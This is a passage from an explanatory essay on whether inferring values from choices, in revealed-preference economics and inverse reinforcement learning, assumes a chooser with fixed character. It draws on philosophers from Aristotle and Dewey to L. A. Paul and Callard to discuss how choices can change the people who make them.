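# Does inferring an agent's values from its choices presume a chooser with a fixed character?

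## What does it mean to infer values from choices?

Inferring values from choices means looking at what someone did and what else they could have done, and concluding something about what they want. Economists do this to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price, and to judge whether the change leaves them better off. Designers of AI systems do it because they want machines that act on human wishes, which are hard to write down as instructions. The economists' method, revealed preference, dates from 1938, and the AI researchers' method, inverse reinforcement learning, came about sixty years later. Both usually rely on records of choices made over days or years, and people can change in that time, sometimes because of those choices. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the inference therefore requires a chooser with a fixed character, and the answer depends largely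 on what "fixed" means.

Suppose that each evening Nora either practises the cello or watches television. She practises on two of the first ten evenings and eight of the next ten. Someone who saw only the first ten would probably conclude that she values television more, and someone who saw only the last ten would conclude that she values the cello more. Someone who counted all twenty would find ten evenings of each and might decide that she hardly minds which she does. The record alone does not settle which of them is right.

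### Preference, utility, reward, value, character

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, where "subjective" means that it belongs to a particular person or group. "Nora prefers television to the cello tonight" states a preference, while "Nora likes television" does not quite, because it names no alternative.

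Utility is a number that economists attach to an option so that options higher in the agent's ranking get higher numbers. The word once meant a quantity of pleasure, but in 1909 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with orderings. Economists now start with the ranking and choose numbers to match it. Saying that Nora watched television because it had more utility for her therefore doesn't explain her choice, since it only restates that she ranked television higher.

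AI researchers use a similar idea, the reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. They model the agent (the person, animal or machine that chooses) as trying to get the largest total over time. An obvious reward function for chess gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward function for Nora would give one number to an evening of scales, another to an evening of television, and perhaps a large one to playing a piece well in the spring. Because only the total matters, she could dislike every minute of the scales and still have good reason to play them.

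Values are what an agent holds to be worth wanting or doing, and they can differ from what it prefers at the moment. Nora may think music is worth the effort and still prefer to spend an evening on the sofa. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. These reasons matter in practice. Suppose one cellist practises for love of the music and another to please a parent. Their rankings may match every evening for years, then differ once the parent dies.

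Character, finally, means the lasting dispositions that give rise to preferences and choices, such as patience, curiosity or a low tolerance for boredom. Economists have often deliberately left it out of their analysis. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall held that each additional unit of a good brings less satisfaction than the one before, but only if there is no time for "any alteration in the character or tastes of the man himself" (quoted in Stigler and Becker, 1977, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*). He was addressing an apparent exception similar to Nora's case, which is that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become.

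### From choices to values, in economics and in AI

An economist who uses revealed preference starts with which options a person had on each occasion and which one they took. If Nora could have watched television but practised instead, the economist concludes that on that evening she ranked practice at least as high as television. The economist learns nothing from options she couldn't have chosen, so the list of alternatives has to be accurate. The economist then collects these conclusions, checks whether they fit together into a single ranking (there is a formal test for this), and uses the ranking to predict what she will do when the options change. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the approach, wanted to define preference by choice and drop all reference to states of mind. Some economists still read it that way and treat the ranking as only a summary of behaviour. Most have not followed him,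 and Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, explain why it is hard to. Economists also want to say whether people are better off, so they need to know what people actually want, and even perfectly regular behaviour can mislead them about this. In one of the paper's examples, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the employer thinks A is the better candidate, but the employer never read the files and always takes the top one. Similarly, the record of Nora's choices doesn't rule out that she does whatever lies nearest the door when she comes in, which may have been the cello in the second ten evenings.

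AI researchers infer rewards from behaviour when they can't easily specify the rewards themselves. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply the reward function. That is easy for chess, but it is not at all clear what to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The researcher instead watches someone who can already do the task and looks for the reward function that person seems to be pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In a typical version, the researcher describes the situations the person can be in, the actions open to them and what each action leads to. The researcher then proposes a reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would behave, compares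 that with the record, and adjusts the proposal until the two agree as closely as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the project's measure of route quality.

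Several reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent walks from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. To decide between these explanations, the observer needs something beyond the record of behaviour. Choices can also depend on beliefs. Someone may choose one sweet over another just because they like it, but a student's choice of degree depends on what they think it will lead to. An observer who gets those beliefs wrong will get the student's values wrong too.

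Economists who study sequences of decisions and AI researchers who study demonstrations arrived separately at much the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust show. The main difference is that AI researchers want a machine that can do the task, while economists want to know what would happen under a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars about as heavily as any country, with so little variation that economists couldn't learn from its history what a lower tax would do. Instead, they inferred what Danes want in a car from the choices they made under the high tax, then calculated how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. That forecast depends on Danes wanting the same things from a car after the reform as before it.

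### Three senses of "fixed"

A single evening's choice is evidence about that evening. To draw a conclusion about Nora from twenty evenings, or about Nora next month from her choices last month, the observer has to treat something as constant. That something could be at least three different things, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

The most demanding requirement, in everyday terms, is that Nora's values are *stable over the record*, or the same at every observed choice. A different requirement is that her values are *unaffected by the choice*, so that choosing the cello or the television does not itself alter the values the observer is trying to infer. The loosest requirement is that her values follow a *fixed rule of change*, which lets them change as long as they are governed by a law or a higher-level standard of hers that stays the same.

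Either of these can easily hold without the other. Suppose that after the tenth evening a friend takes Nora to a recital and she comes home caring about music as she never did before. Her values change during the record, but her own evenings with the cello didn't cause the change, so her values are still unaffected by her choices. Now suppose instead that she switched only because her favourite series ended on the tenth evening, and that she valued music and television exactly as much on the twentieth evening as on the first. The practice was slowly changing her, though, and a month later she can't imagine life without it. Her values were stable over the record, but her choices still altered them. Values cannot vary across a record of one evening, yet the single choice it contains may still change the person who makes it.

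To illustrate the third sense, suppose each evening of practice makes Nora fonder of the cello by the same small amount, while watching television doesn't change her values. Her values change during the twenty evenings, and her choices cause the change, so her character isn't fixed in either of the stricter senses. But the rule governing the change stays the same, and an observer who knew it could follow her values from one evening to the next. A standard can also stay fixed while her values change. If Nora had always wanted to become someone her old teacher would respect, her tastes might change a great deal while serving that same aim.

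An agent's values can also change without following a rule. Suppose Nora had been to a dozen similar recitals and felt nothing, and neither her habits nor any longer-standing aim explains why this one affected her. Her choices still wouldn't change her values, but no rule would connect her old values to her new ones. Someone could write a rule afterwards that fits those twenty evenings, since a sufficiently complicated rule can fit anything. So the third sense has content only if the rule also holds for evenings the observer hasn't seen.

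Some technical work already relies on this last kind of fixity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) includes an analysis of agents whose reward function jumps from time to time according to a Markov chain, a random process in which the odds of the next step depend only on the present state. Those odds stay fixed even as the reward changes. The algorithm tracks the reward without any information about the chain, and the researchers assume the chain only to work out how accurate the tracking will be. So someone can infer an agent's values without knowing any rule for how they change, but may still need to assume such a rule to judge how far to trust the result.

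### Fixed values and mistaken choices

The familiar complaint that people choose badly is separate from the question of whether their values stay fixed. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone with clear desires and measurable happiness who behaves exactly as if to minimize that happiness. The cause might be a mental problem or a rule of thumb unrelated to what the person wants. The person's values need never change, and the choices fit a single ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of the person's own. Nora could be the opposite case, choosing each evening what she then values most while her values drift from week to week.

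In practice, learning what one values can look a lot like a change in values. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a person chooses nearly as well as possible, while real people are often still finding out what they like. Their example is a film-watcher who tries a range of genres before discovering that thrillers are the favourite. In their model, the viewing habits change while the underlying reward function stays the same. Nora's two evenings of practice followed by eight would fit this model well. On this reading, she loved the cello from the start and needed a few tries to realise it.

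Researchers have standard ways to allow for choices that don't seem to fit a person's values. Economists tend to assume that the person saw something the observer missed, so Nora's two evenings of television in the second ten might be the nights she came home with a headache. AI researchers more often build randomness into their model of the agent. In the most common model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, the agent is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. Both approaches can account for a good deal of variation around a set of values, but the observer can't use them to tell whether the values themselves have changed.

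### Two positions

One view is that every choice expresses lasting values that the chooser already held. The opposing view is that some choices create the values they seem to express.

Stigler and Becker defend an economist's version of the first. Tastes, they write, are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their account of Marshall's music lover, listening builds skill and a skilled listener gets more out of each hour, so the listening increases although the underlying taste has not changed. Nora, on this account, practised more in the second ten evenings because she had begun to get more out of practising. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain.

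The philosopher Robert Nozick expressed the second position in 1981 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He held that reasons do not come with precise weights already attached, and that the decision process is "not one of discovering such precise weights but of assigning them". Before the eleventh evening, there may have been no fact about how much music mattered to Nora compared with rest. On this view, she gave music a weight by picking up the cello. This doesn't show that she changed, because the weight might last only for that evening. The position also has to claim that some of these weights last and become part of who she is. If they do, even a complete account of Nora on the tenth evening would have left out something she came to value by the twentieth, because she had not yet decided it.

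## How does deciding what to become differ from solving a problem?

Someone who solves a problem knows what would count as success and looks for a way to reach it. A driver choosing between two roads to the airport wants to catch her flight whichever road she takes. This is problem-solving within fixed ends, since her reasoning never questions the goal. A student choosing between law school and a seminary, however, may end up with different ideas about what makes a life go well depending on the choice, so the lawyer and the priest the student could become might judge the decision by different standards. This is a character-shaping choice, one that alters the dispositions or values of the person who makes it.

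Writers who contrast deciding what to become with solving a problem usually make two claims. The first is that people sometimes deliberate about which ends to have, as well as how to reach them. The second is that choosing changes the person who chooses. Either could be true without the other. A graduate might take a job in debt collection purely for the money and grow hard-hearted without having considered that this could happen. Someone else might agonise for years over what sort of person to be and stay much the same. If people do deliberate about their ends, there may be no finished ranking of those ends for an observer to infer before the choice. If choosing changes people, a ranking the observer inferred correctly may be out of date a year later.

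### Ends and what they consist in

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denied that people deliberate about ends. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal, he wrote, nor an orator whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work out how to achieve it. He defined choice as a deliberate desire for something in our own power, and held that it concerns the means to an end. This account would suit an economist, because the doctor's end stays fixed while the doctor reasons. A record of treatments is therefore evidence of what the doctor wants and of what he or she believes will achieve it.

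Yet Aristotle also thought that people's acts make their characters. Elsewhere in the same work he says that people become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. Someone who has become unjust can't become just merely by wishing to, any more than a person who has thrown a stone can call it back, although throwing it was up to them. And what looks good to people depends on their characters, so they are partly responsible for the ends they later take for granted. Nora can reason well on Tuesday from what she wants that day, while what she does each Tuesday slowly changes what she wants. On this view, choices affect values in a regular way, and Aristotle expected lawgivers to make citizens good by training their habits. An observer who understood how habits form would have something like a fixed rule for how a person's values change.

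Aristotle's claim that nobody deliberates about ends has been harder to defend. In 1962 the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued that serious deliberation is very often about ends, because people have several that they can't all pursue and need to decide which matter more. The British philosopher David Wiggins offered a more charitable reading of Aristotle in the 1970s. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is closer to "what is towards the end", and it covers what an end consists in as well as what causes it. Someone who wants a worthwhile evening usually needs to decide what that would be, not find a technique for producing it. In 1994 the American philosopher Henry Richardson built a fuller account on this idea, in which people make a vague end more specific, check the result against their other ends, and revise where the two clash.

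A doctor and a dying patient must choose between several more weeks in hospital and fewer weeks at home. Both want what is best for the patient's health, but that aim doesn't tell them which to choose until they decide what it means for someone who won't recover. An observer could accurately describe their decision as a means to an old end or as the adoption of a new one, but could not have predicted it from the old end. Many decisions are probably like this. The aim stays the same in name while the person works out almost everything that matters about it, so the boundary between solving a problem and deciding what to value is blurred.

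### Dewey on deliberation and calculation

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American philosopher John Dewey described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal". It begins when a person's habits and impulses pull in different directions and action stops. The person then imagines following each course in turn and reacts to the imagined scenes with pleasure, boredom or dread, much as they would to real ones. The rehearsal ends when they find a course that lets them act, ideally one that gives each of the competing tendencies some part. Dewey was arguing against utilitarians who held that people decide by estimating the pleasures and pains each course would bring and adding them up. He thought they had mistaken a special case for the whole of deliberation.

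Dewey accepted that people calculate. A man who has decided to take a walk and is comparing routes already has a fixed goal, as does an investor choosing between a bond and a stock. But the man may instead be deciding whether to walk at all or to stay with a friend who has grown peevish and dull from long confinement. Dewey thought that treating these options as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing misrepresented the facts. Someone choosing between business and teaching faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, and what is at stake, he wrote, is "what kind of person one is to become".

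Dewey's best argument against calculation starts from the fact that future pleasures depend on what a person will be like by then, which people can affect. A sympathetic man could harden himself until other people's suffering no longer bothered him, or until he even enjoyed it, and his future satisfactions might well add up to more. He can't use the sum to decide whether to do this, because his choice determines what goes into the sum. A defender of calculation could reply that the man should use his present values, by which the cruel future looks terrible. Dewey would agree that the man will react that way. He thought people's forecasts mostly project what pleases and annoys them now, so they are better evidence of present character than of what will happen. But then the man is deciding by his present sympathies, not by the total of future pleasure.

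Dewey called it a great error to suppose that people have no preferences until they choose. In his view they have too many, and choosing turns the competing ones into a single unified preference. If Nora picks up the cello after an hour's hesitation, an observer can conclude that she now prefers to practise, but not that she preferred it all along. In the 1932 edition of their ethics textbook, Dewey and James Tufts wrote that a choice both reveals the existing self and forms the future one. A choice can therefore be good evidence about the person who makes it, yet change them enough to be poor evidence about the person who lives with the result.

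### Stuart's typewriter

Dewey said that, as far as he knew, the American philosopher Henry Waldgrave Stuart was the first to distinguish economic from moral valuation. In 1917 Stuart argued that even ordinary shopping can change what the shopper wants. Economists usually supposed that buyers compare satisfactions they already know about. That describes a habitual smoker buying tobacco much better than it describes someone buying a first typewriter. The machine saves time and makes writing less of a chore, so its owner may begin to enjoy a correspondence that used to weigh on the conscience. Stuart held that such a buyer is comparing a present way of life with another whose rewards nobody can measure in advance, and works out what the machine is worth only while making the comparison. He admitted that this sounds extravagant for a typewriter and said he was deliberately overstating the case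 to make the type of decision clear.

One could object that the buyer was always the sort of person who would take to typing, and that the purchase only brought this out. Stuart answered that anyone can say this about any change after it happens, but that it can't be used to predict anything beforehand. Before the purchase, he wrote, the buyer was "of no sort decisively". This is a good answer to someone who infers a hidden disposition only after seeing the result, but it fails against someone who can predict, perhaps from the habits of earlier buyers, which people will take to the machine. Stuart gave examples but no evidence on whether anyone could make such predictions.

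### Knight's argument that wants are not data

The economist Frank Knight drew a more drastic conclusion, which is that wants cannot serve a science as its basic facts. Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A science has to talk about things that stay put. Otherwise its statements stop being true after somebody makes them, and there is no point in making them.
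2. Wants change and grow, and it is in their nature to do so.
3. People know this about themselves. What the ordinary person chiefly wants is "more, and better wants", and they treat whatever they are pursuing at the moment as provisional.
4. So wants are not ultimately data. Economists can treat them as given for a particular purpose, but only provisionally.

Other economists had already complained that wants are unstable. Knight quotes J. M. Clark's observation that one department of a business may supply the desires that the other departments then satisfy. That describes advertising, which works on people from outside, whereas Knight was describing how wants look to the person who has them. A chess player acts as if capturing pieces were the supreme value in life, but knows that it isn't. Knight thought most civilised aims are like this. He pointed out that people spend as much ingenuity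 getting into trouble as getting out of it, and would refuse to live in a utopia where everything ran smoothly. He also thought ordinary people don't regard tastes as beyond criticism. They think some are simply wrong, and they strive more for what they believe they ought to want than for what they would like if left to themselves.

Knight's argument is weakest at its first step. A science of wants could survive constant change if wants changed by a fixed rule, just as astronomers can predict the positions of moving planets because the laws of motion stay the same. Knight denied that people's conscious behaviour follows laws, but he argued for this largely from everyday observation and literature, including the story of Faust. Such examples show that people are restless, but their restlessness might be quite regular. He also accepted that something can be constant over a short period and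 variable over a long one. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt a prediction of Nora's choices next week based on the past month, but much more reason to doubt a claim about what she values at forty based on her choices at twenty.

### Is the wish for better wants a fixed end?

If everyone wants better wants, then everyone seems to have at least one fixed end. Deciding what to become would then just be problem-solving on a larger scale, with Nora looking for the best way to become a better person as the driver looks for the best road. Knight recognised this difficulty, conceding that people need a standard to criticise an end, and that this standard "can logically only be another end", which they have to take as given while they use it. He even concluded that, scientifically, this leaves no place for anything but economics in the field of value. He answered that standards are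 no more stable than wants, and that nobody can give a rule for judging values beyond the advice to use good judgment.

The objection works when the standard stays the same, as it would if Nora had always wanted her old teacher's respect and the teacher's opinions never changed. An observer who discovered that goal could predict much of what she will do, however much her tastes change.

The general version contains a logical error, though. People may need some standard every time they criticise their ends, but it doesn't follow that they use the same one every time, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. Nora might give up television because it leaves her no time for music. Later she might give up competitions because they are spoiling her friendships. Later still, she might come to doubt some of those friendships, by a standard of honesty she picked up from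 playing in a quartet. She relies on some standard at each step, but none stays fixed throughout. Richardson's account, in which people adjust each of their ends in light of the others, allows for this.

A defender could still insist that Nora wanted better wants all along. Perhaps she did, but then "better" means whatever she counts as better at the time, and knowing that she had this end would give an observer no idea what she would do next. Knight made a similar complaint about the economist's law that people prefer more wealth to less, which holds because "wealth" covers everything people want. An end is useful for inference only if it rules something out. The objection does show that some apparent changes of character are problem-solving, but in other cases it keeps the end fixed only by making it compatible with any choice.

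### Buchanan's chooser

James Buchanan, who studied under Knight and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, used the distinction to criticize the standard theory of choice. In an address he published in 1964, he said that if he knows what he wants, "a computer can make all of my choices for me". If he doesn't know, no computer can work out his utility function, because it doesn't really exist. The Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* illustrates the first case with a glass of beer on sale at $5 or $6, which people would say is not much of a choice. Alain Marciano explains in a review for Econlib that any outside observer, not just a computer, could solve the problem equally well for someone certain of their wants.

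By 1979 Buchanan was putting more weight on how people change themselves. His essay "Natural and Artifactual Man" contrasts a natural animal, whose behaviour follows from its genes and surroundings, with a person who is partly their own construction. Sugden's *What should economists do now?* highlights two of his examples: people spend money on education to become who they want to be, and someone can learn, through study and practice, to appreciate music that doesn't move them today. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), Buchanan objects to calling spending on education capital investment, which is how Stigler and Becker had treated listening to music in 1977. His reason is that an investor expects to be the same person when the income arrives, while a student will have become someone else, with a different utility function.

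He thought people want liberty because they don't yet know who they will want to become. Philosophers have since studied the related cases of transformative choice, in which an experience changes what the chooser values, and aspiration, the slow effort to acquire a value one only partly understands.

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), Buchanan generalised the claim about rankings. Economists can fit a function to a person's past choices, as if the person had been maximising it, but he held that the function comes into being as the person chooses. He argued that even an all-knowing planner could not have known it beforehand, unless people lack free will.

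Buchanan's argument about the computer doesn't distinguish between not knowing what one wants and there being nothing to know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film-watcher who hasn't yet discovered a liking for thrillers, and a computer with enough of the viewing record might discover it first. Buchanan also leaves out the person Dewey describes, who has several real preferences but no overall ranking of them.

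A choice can be predictable without being mechanical. Sugden, who considers himself a follower of Buchanan in most respects, reports that over five years he chose between coffee and Coke hundreds of times and, he is fairly sure, always took coffee. Anyone could have predicted this, but he never felt compelled, and he could imagine wanting a Coke one day. People can also make a choice that shapes their character while believing they are only solving a problem. Sugden says he went to university for the freedom, the ideas and the prospect of a good career, and never thought of it as a way to change his preferences, though it may have changed them.

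Buchanan's claim that people lack rankings before they choose is easier to support than his claim that they make themselves by choosing. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, compares his view with that of researchers who think that people construct preferences when asked for them. In a well-known experiment, people consider an 8 per cent chance of $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $10, each worth $8 on average. They tend to put a higher price on the $100 bet, yet take the $10 bet when choosing between the two. Since the answer depends on the question, it is hard to say which bet they preferred before anyone asked. But pricing a bet doesn't change who someone is, so Buchanan still needed some account of how people remake themselves. Lewis and Dold (2019), in *James Buchanan on the Nature of Choice*, argue that he should have said more about what enables people to think creatively about who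 they are.

### Taylor on judging one's own desires

In the mid-1970s the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor suggested what that thinking might involve. He distinguished weak evaluation, in which people weigh options by what they want more, from strong evaluation, in which they judge whether the wants themselves are worthy. Nora evaluates weakly if she watches television because she feels more like it tonight, but strongly if she thinks that giving in would be lazy and would make her a lesser person.

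Strong evaluation doesn't have to change the person doing it. Someone may learn in childhood to despise laziness and apply that standard for life without doubting it, in which case the standard is as fixed as any economic model requires. Values become less settled when people question their standards. Taylor thought that they then have no higher standard to consult and can only try to put into words what matters to them. He believed that finding the words partly changes what they care about, although some attempts are more faithful than others.

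Taylor did not think that people can create values just by choosing. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man in wartime France torn between joining the Free French and staying with a mother who depended on him. Sartre held that no principle could settle the matter and that the young man simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the dilemma exists only because both claims already matter to him. If choosing gave them their importance, he could end the dilemma by declaring one unimportant. The same limit applies to Nozick's suggestion that people assign weights to their reasons as they decide. Nora's decision might settle how much music matters to her compared with rest, but both must have mattered already for her to have anything to decide.

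### Murdoch's objection

The philosopher Iris Murdoch, in essays collected in 1970, argued that philosophers give far too much weight to the moment of choice. She imagined a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, noisy and childish, but is scrupulously polite to her. Suspecting that she may be snobbish or jealous, she tries to look again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Her outward behaviour stays the same throughout. Murdoch adds that we could suppose the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that nobody could attribute the change to anything the older woman did. If moral effort is mostly this kind of attention, people have largely settled their choices before they face a decision, and the choice mainly reveals what they have come to see.

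Dewey's own view of large decisions is surprisingly close to this. He thought they do little more than reveal the accumulated force of many trivial ones. Both writers offer some encouragement to someone who infers values from choices. If people's values are already in place when they choose, their choices are a fair guide to those values, and choosing may leave the values unchanged.

The same example also shows that a person's behavior can stay the same while her values change. The mother-in-law behaved just as warmly when she despised the young woman as when she admired her, so anyone who took her conduct at face value would have been wrong about her at the start and would have missed the change. Attention also depends partly on earlier choices. The mother-in-law chose to look again, and people choose where to live, whom to see and how to spend their evenings, all of which affects what they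 notice. Practicing the cello involves listening closely to it, and by the twentieth evening Nora may hear things in a piece that she couldn't have heard at the start. Murdoch's objection is strong against the idea that people create their values at the moment of decision, but much weaker against Aristotle's view that what people do repeatedly affects what they will later find worth doing.

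## What does a choice reveal when it changes the chooser?

Suppose Nora resigns from an accountancy firm to study the cello full time. Ten years later she is a professional musician who can hardly remember why her old job appealed to her. An observer who saw her resign and knew her other options wants to know what the resignation showed about her values.

Philosophers give three main answers. One is that Nora already valued music more than her job, and her resignation revealed it. Another is that she didn't yet value music that much but wanted to become someone who did, so her choice revealed only a higher-order value, meaning a value about what to value. The third is that she had no settled ranking of the two lives, and choosing helped to create one. All three are consistent with her resignation, but they differ about what would have happened if she had stayed at the firm. She would probably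 have gone on missing music if she already valued it more, but if choosing helped to create her ranking, then after ten more years of accountancy she might have been just as sure that she was an accountant at heart.

### Decisions too big for decision theory

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory, the mathematical account of how to choose well given one's beliefs and desires, to Newton's physics, in that both work for medium-sized things. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) illustrates her idea with groceries. Someone planning the week's shopping has fairly stable tastes and a rough idea of prices, so it makes sense to weigh costs and benefits. In front of a shelf of identical corn flakes, the same person has nothing to weigh and just picks a box. At the other extreme are decisions that would change the tastes the shopper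 uses to weigh the options.

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, used the word "opting" for making a choice that a person knows will transform her core beliefs and desires and knows she can't take back. The option she turns down keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a "shadow presence", and she may measure her life against it for years. Edward VIII opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and so might a gifted young person who has to choose between the concert piano and mathematics.

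Suppose an opter gathers the evidence, makes sure that his desires are consistent, and takes the option that best satisfies them. Later his beliefs and desires change, so what it is rational for him to do then depends on a new "rationality base". His choice was good evidence of what he wanted beforehand. But he couldn't consult the desires he was about to acquire, and Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover his case. She left open whether people can at least opt reasonably. She thought one sensible strategy was to make the decision smaller, for example by living with someone before marrying them.

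People can also change their lives without opting. A convert, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, feels that there is no alternative and comes to see the old life as wrong. A drifter makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. An observer can easily confuse these cases. Heinrich Heine became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, while St Paul did so after an overwhelming experience, so the same outward act was evidence of ambition in one man and of a new faith in the other. Drifting is even harder to interpret, because each step may be accurate evidence of a small preference while the steps together lead to a career that the person never preferred to any alternative. Ullmann-Margalit mentions research suggesting that lawbreakers often drift into a life of crime.

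Ullmann-Margalit denies that values stay stable over a record containing a big decision, and that the choice leaves them unaffected. She also gives reason to doubt that they change by a fixed rule. In work that followed the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone who learns something new can calculate her new beliefs from her old ones. Ullmann-Margalit thought that a big decision disturbs too many beliefs and desires at once for that. Her argument shows only that the chooser can't work out the rule, not that there isn't one. In a note to a later version of the essay, *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) pointed out that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population. Someone who has studied ten thousand marriages may have a good idea of how marriage changes people, even if the people getting married don't.

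### Choosing what one can't imagine

The American philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices famous with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach them what something is like when they could not have learned this otherwise, and it can change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an experience that does both. Paul's own central example is having a child. Paul, in *Choosing the self we want to be*, imagines a couple with enough money and good enough health that the decision depends mainly on what they want their future to be like. Her argument that they can't decide in the standard way goes roughly as follows:

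1. To choose by expected utility, the couple must put a value on each outcome, including life with a child.
2. Much of that value depends on what being a parent is like for them, including how they will feel about it.
3. They can't know what it is like until they are parents.
4. So they can't put a value on it beforehand, and they can't compare it with staying childless.

They also face Ullmann-Margalit's difficulty, because a child may change the preferences by which they would judge the result.

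Paul suggests that the couple instead ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, since they can judge how much discovery is worth to them without knowing what they will find. On this account, an observer who learns that they are having a child can conclude at most that they hold a higher-order value, a preference for finding out over staying as they are. The observer can't conclude that they expected to enjoy it. Even the weaker inference holds only for couples who decide as Paul recommends, and her account is advice about how to choose rather than a description of how people do.

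Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2017 that decision theory can treat such choices as ordinary uncertainty. People rarely know exactly how an outcome will turn out, but they can still have reasonable expectations about how good it will be. Chang's *Transformative Choices* (2015) develops a similar objection using the case of Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, May might have given a 50 per cent chance that seeing would thrill him, a 35 per cent chance that it would confuse and depress him, and a 10 per cent chance that it would scare him. Suppose he rated these outcomes at 10, −4 and −6 and counted the remaining 5 per cent as 0. The operation would then have had an expected value of 5 − 1.4 − 0.6 = 3, compared with 0 for staying blind. Chang adds that May could ask people in similar positions, and that much of what was at stake,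 such as depending less on others, had little to do with how seeing feels.

This answers the problem of ignorance convincingly, but it is less convincing on the problem of changing preferences, because somebody has to supply the ratings. In the example, May supplies them before the operation, and she might rate the same confusion quite differently afterwards. Chang replies that decision theorists' default rule is to use present preferences, informed by whatever one expects to prefer later.

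If people follow that rule, their choices do reveal values they already hold, as long as the observer accounts for their predictions about themselves. For example, the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day be rich and expects to turn conservative. He signs away his future wealth in a contract that only his wife can revoke. The contract is evidence of what he values now and of his belief that he will stop valuing it. But the rule also lets future preferences affect present ones. Chang describes someone who dreads having a child, learns that she might well be ecstatic once she had one, and so comes to prefer taking the risk. Her choice then reveals both how she feels about children and how she regards the person she may become.

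Paul denies that values stay stable over a record that spans the birth of a child. Whether she also denies that they are "unaffected by the choice" depends on how strictly one reads that phrase, because in her cases most of the change comes from the experience rather than the decision. The couple's values may be much the same just after they decide as just before, so the later change doesn't hinder an observer who wants to know only what they valued when they chose. Her argument also allows that parenthood may change people by some fixed rule. She claims that prospective parents can't use such a rule to learn what their own lives would be like.

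### Wanting to have different wants

The idea of a higher-order value owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In 1971 he described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. A desire about one's own desires is called a second-order desire. If Nora's tastes change but her second-order desires don't, an observer still has something constant to look for.

Sometimes this works very well. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes giving up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary. She already valued hospitality and decided that a good guest should enjoy what the hosts serve, so she set out to change her tastes as well as her behaviour, which she calls self-cultivation. An observer who had seen only her first few refusals would have concluded that she minded eating meat more than offending her hosts, but one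 who knew how much hospitality mattered to her could have predicted that the refusals wouldn't last. She changed her tastes to meet a higher-level standard that stayed the same, and such a standard is one form of a fixed rule of change.

Second-order desires can change too. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had. He had a child, became just as boring as he had feared, and was happy. Beforehand he had wanted not to have a parent's preferences, and afterwards he apparently approved of having them. An observer who had treated his earlier second-order desire as the fixed part of his character would have been wrong about both his first-order and his second-order desires.

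### Aspiration

Agnes Callard, an American philosopher, thinks that people can also work towards a value they don't yet have and only partly understand, which she calls aspiration. She gives the example of starting a doctorate in classics in her early twenties. She would have said only vaguely that she hoped for a fulfilling life, because any fulfilment she could picture getting from classics was very different from any she had known. She translated thousands of pages and memorised dates and places, and gradually began to see what classicists see in the texts. She says the value she was trying to acquire drove this process, whereas in Hungary she had known what to change and why from a value she already had, hospitality.

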